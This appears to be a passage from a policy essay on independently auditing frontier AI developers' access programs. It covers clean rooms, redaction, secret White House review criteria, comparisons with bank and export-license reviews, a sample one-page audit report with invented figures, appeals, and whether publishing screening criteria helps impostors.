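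A clean room is a locked-down computer system, or a physical room, where auditors can read documents but not take them away. In the version Gomez and colleagues describe, auditors can't copy text, attach a drive or capture the screen, and the system records everything they do. For the most sensitive material, auditors would have to work in a secure facility at the developer's headquarters. Gomez and colleagues would also give each auditor only the access their task requires.

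Every arrangement of this kind protects secrets at some cost in credibility:

| Arrangement | What it protects | Cost in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in place of applicants' names | Applicants' identities | The auditor may not notice that two applicants have the same owner |
| Clean room | Documents | Outsiders can't recheck the evidence |
| Staff with security clearances | Classified reasons | The government decides who is cleared, so it partly chooses its own auditors |
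| Redacted report | Details that would help impostors | Readers can't tell a secret from an embarrassment |

If the developer runs the clean room, it could also see from the system's records which files the auditor opened and work out which executive was under suspicion. An outside company should run the room and keep those records.

An outside reviewer can partly resolve doubts about redaction by reading the full text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of a document about an Anthropic risk assessment and could then say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. But Gomez and colleagues point out that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions, not on the underlying evidence. An access auditor should see the complete files for at least the sampled requests.

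Some developers will refuse to hand over certain records. Under the Brundage proposal, an auditor who gets no good reason for a refusal should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors may. If a developer withholds every message between its sales staff and its reviewers, for example, the auditor should state that the developer prevented the test for favoritism and give no assurance on that point, but shouldn't accuse the developer of favoritism on that basis.

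### When the government makes the decision

An auditor who works for the developer can learn that officials objected to an applicant, but probably not why. The rules are secret, and any written reasons are in government files. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House would not reveal who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

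In September, more than 25 organizations from left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The group, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules, according to Stan (2026) in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Democrats were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), and the administration was still refusing to publish the framework in early November.

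De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says roughly 100 organizations are approved and calls the list an industrial policy without accountability. The piece is opinion, but its complaint about unpublished criteria is easy to confirm. Nobody outside the government can judge whether an organization belongs on the list without knowing what the list is for. A cleared auditor could judge this if officials have written any criteria.

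The government's AI evaluators would be a poor choice for this job. They work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

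The center's staff test models, and people who answer to the White House can't credibly judge its decisions about who gets access, though some people think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

The reporting line also affects who else could investigate. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency have inspectors general, but the White House has none, so moving a decision there takes it outside their usual jurisdiction. GAO can ask the White House for records, but a court dismissed its 2002 lawsuit seeking records from Vice President Cheney's energy task force. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A congressional committee with subpoena power may therefore be the only outside body able to compel disclosure, and it usually does so only when the majority party wants to.

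An auditor needs both the developer's log and the government's. Suppose the developer's log shows that it sent officials 120 names, while the government's shows 112 received, 95 approved and 17 refused. Eight names are missing from the government's log, and those applicants may still be waiting. An inspector general and a private auditor could compare the two logs in confidence and publish the counts and waiting times without naming anyone. De Mooy wants something similar every year, with a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress if the reviewing authority fails to report.

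### Official reviews of banks and export licenses

US officials have already reviewed two comparable kinds of decision. An August 2025 executive order told bank regulators to look for customers whom banks had refused for political reasons or because of their lawful business. That December, the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had made inappropriate distinctions between customers in lawful industries from 2020 to 2023. The industries included oil and gas, coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. Some policies restricted service, while others required extra approvals to provide it.

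The OCC was right to count extra approvals as restrictions, since having to wait for a senior manager's signature leaves a customer worse off. But its December report covered banks' policies and gave no count of customers wrongly refused. The OCC was still working through thousands of complaints. The executive order had also declared in advance that banks were wrongly refusing customers, which made it harder for a regulator to report that they weren't. An access audit that starts from a politician's accusation would have the same problem.

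Export licensing is closer to AI access, because officials decide whether a buyer can be trusted with a dangerous product. In 2006 GAO examined the Commerce Department bureau that licenses goods with both civilian and military uses. The bureau measured how efficiently it processed applications, but not how well its decisions protected the country. GAO also found that the bureau's watchlist of about 50,000 names omitted 147 parties that had broken export rules or given the government other reasons for suspicion. GAO blamed the omissions on a lack of criteria for who belonged on the list and a failure to review it regularly. The bureau had reviewed the licensing system itself after the attacks of September 2001, but GAO couldn't judge that review because officials hadn't documented it.

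In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on these licenses covering about six months. The government had approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for suppliers of the Chinese company Huawei, and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers of the chipmaker SMIC. The Commerce Department complained that an arbitrary snapshot could politicize licensing. The complaint had some merit, because one can't tell from totals whether any single license was a mistake. But the release showed that a government can publish counts of sensitive approvals without disclosing the individual files.

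### A model report

A public report on the invented program with 2,000 requests could fit on one page. The figures below use the earlier sample of 300 files with 19 errors, and assume that 11 of the errors were wrongful grants and 8 were wrongful denials.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests on the list | 2,000, of which 1,400 granted and 600 denied |
| Missing requests | About 15% of those made outside the official form |
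| Wrongful grants | 11 found; about 35 estimated (2.5% of grants), possibly as many as 66 |
| Wrongful denials | 8 found; about 25 estimated (4.2% of denials), possibly as many as 42 |
| Unexplained disparity | Among applicants whose first application showed weak security, reviewers approved 70% of customers and 50% of others |
| Interventions | Senior staff intervened in 40 requests; 7 of those decisions were wrong |
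| Exceptions | Reviewers waived a requirement 22 times, 9 of them without a written reason |
| Not tested | Requests refused by telephone; the government's reasons for its objections |

The report should give the error rates for grants and denials separately, because a denied applicant could learn little from the combined rate of 3% about the chance of a mistake in cases like theirs. The ranges for the two rates overlap, though, so it would be wrong to conclude that reviewers are worse at denials than at grants. The upper limits are also rough because there were so few errors.

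Publishing results for very small groups can reveal decisions about individual applicants. If the report said that the program had approved two of six rivals, people in the industry could probably guess which two. The public version could say that there were too few rivals to test, and the board and any regulator could get the figures in the full version.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that the report state its scope, assurance level, the reasoning behind each conclusion and the auditor's recommendations. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded, but it could not rewrite the conclusions. If the developer published only a summary, the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair.

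Each finding needs an owner and a deadline. Adapted from a sample in the paper by Gomez and colleagues, one might read:

- **Finding (high risk):** Reviewers approved six firms that failed the criteria after senior staff had written to them.
- **Recommendation:** Record every such message, and have a reviewer who hasn't seen it make the decision.
- **Developer's response:** Accepted, from March 31.
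- **Owner:** Head of the access program.

### Reopened cases, reasons and appeals

The developer should first reopen the eight wrongful denials and decide them under the criteria in force when the firms applied. If it has since tightened the rules, it should treat these firms as it treated members who got in under the old ones.

The files that the auditor didn't read probably contain about 17 more wrongful denials. The plan left 375 ordinary denials unread, with perhaps ten mistakes among them, and rereading these would take the developer about 75 hours for each mistake it found. It would do better to send every denied applicant the specific reason and invite corrections. A firm that learns it was denied for lack of a client contract will know at once whether it sent one.

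The 11 wrongful grants need more care because some of these firms may be in the middle of a repair. The developer could give each firm 30 days to show that it now qualifies, unless the firm may be an impostor or has access to an especially dangerous capability.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the first decision, which most programs don't promise today. It has to be quick, since a model's lead over its competitors may last only months. Ten working days would be a reasonable limit for most cases. To keep impostors from trying endlessly, a program could allow only one appeal for each denial. When officials make the decision, De Mooy wants them to explain in writing the evidence and the standard they applied, with narrow redactions for national security, and to allow an appeal to a different government authority.

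The auditor should count successful appeals but not treat the success rate of appeals as the error rate for all denials. If 30% of appeals succeed, far fewer than 30% of all denials may be wrong, because applicants with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Some findings will require new criteria. If two reviewers disagree and a panel finds both answers defensible, the developer should rewrite the criterion and have reviewers decide the same files again. If disagreements then fall from, say, 20 in 100 files to eight, the new wording is clearer, though it could still keep out the wrong people.

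A private auditor can't force a developer to do any of this, but it can publish a yearly list of the recommendations the developer accepted and didn't carry out. A regulator could order the corrections.

### Does publishing the criteria help attackers?

Developers and officials can object that an impostor could learn from published criteria what to fake. De Mooy answers with the example of export controls. For decades the US government has published the technical limits above which a product needs a license, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials judged the risks.

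The comparison is imperfect because an applicant can invent a client more easily than an exporter can disguise a computer's performance. The better lesson for access programs is to publish what an applicant must prove, but not how reviewers check it. Anthropic already publishes a detailed list of evidence for Red Team Access, and doesn't have to reveal which databases its staff search or which inconsistencies make them suspicious.

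Publishing a criterion helps an attacker less if the criterion is hard to meet. An impostor who reads that a business registration must be a year old still has to wait a year or buy an older company. If reviewers secretly favor applicants with professional websites, disclosing this would make the test useless within a week. But that test offers little protection even when secret, because an impostor can make such a website in an afternoon, and it probably turns away honest firms with plain websites.

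Applicants could also work out secret screening criteria by trial and error. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, so a patient impostor could change one detail each time and learn what gets approved.
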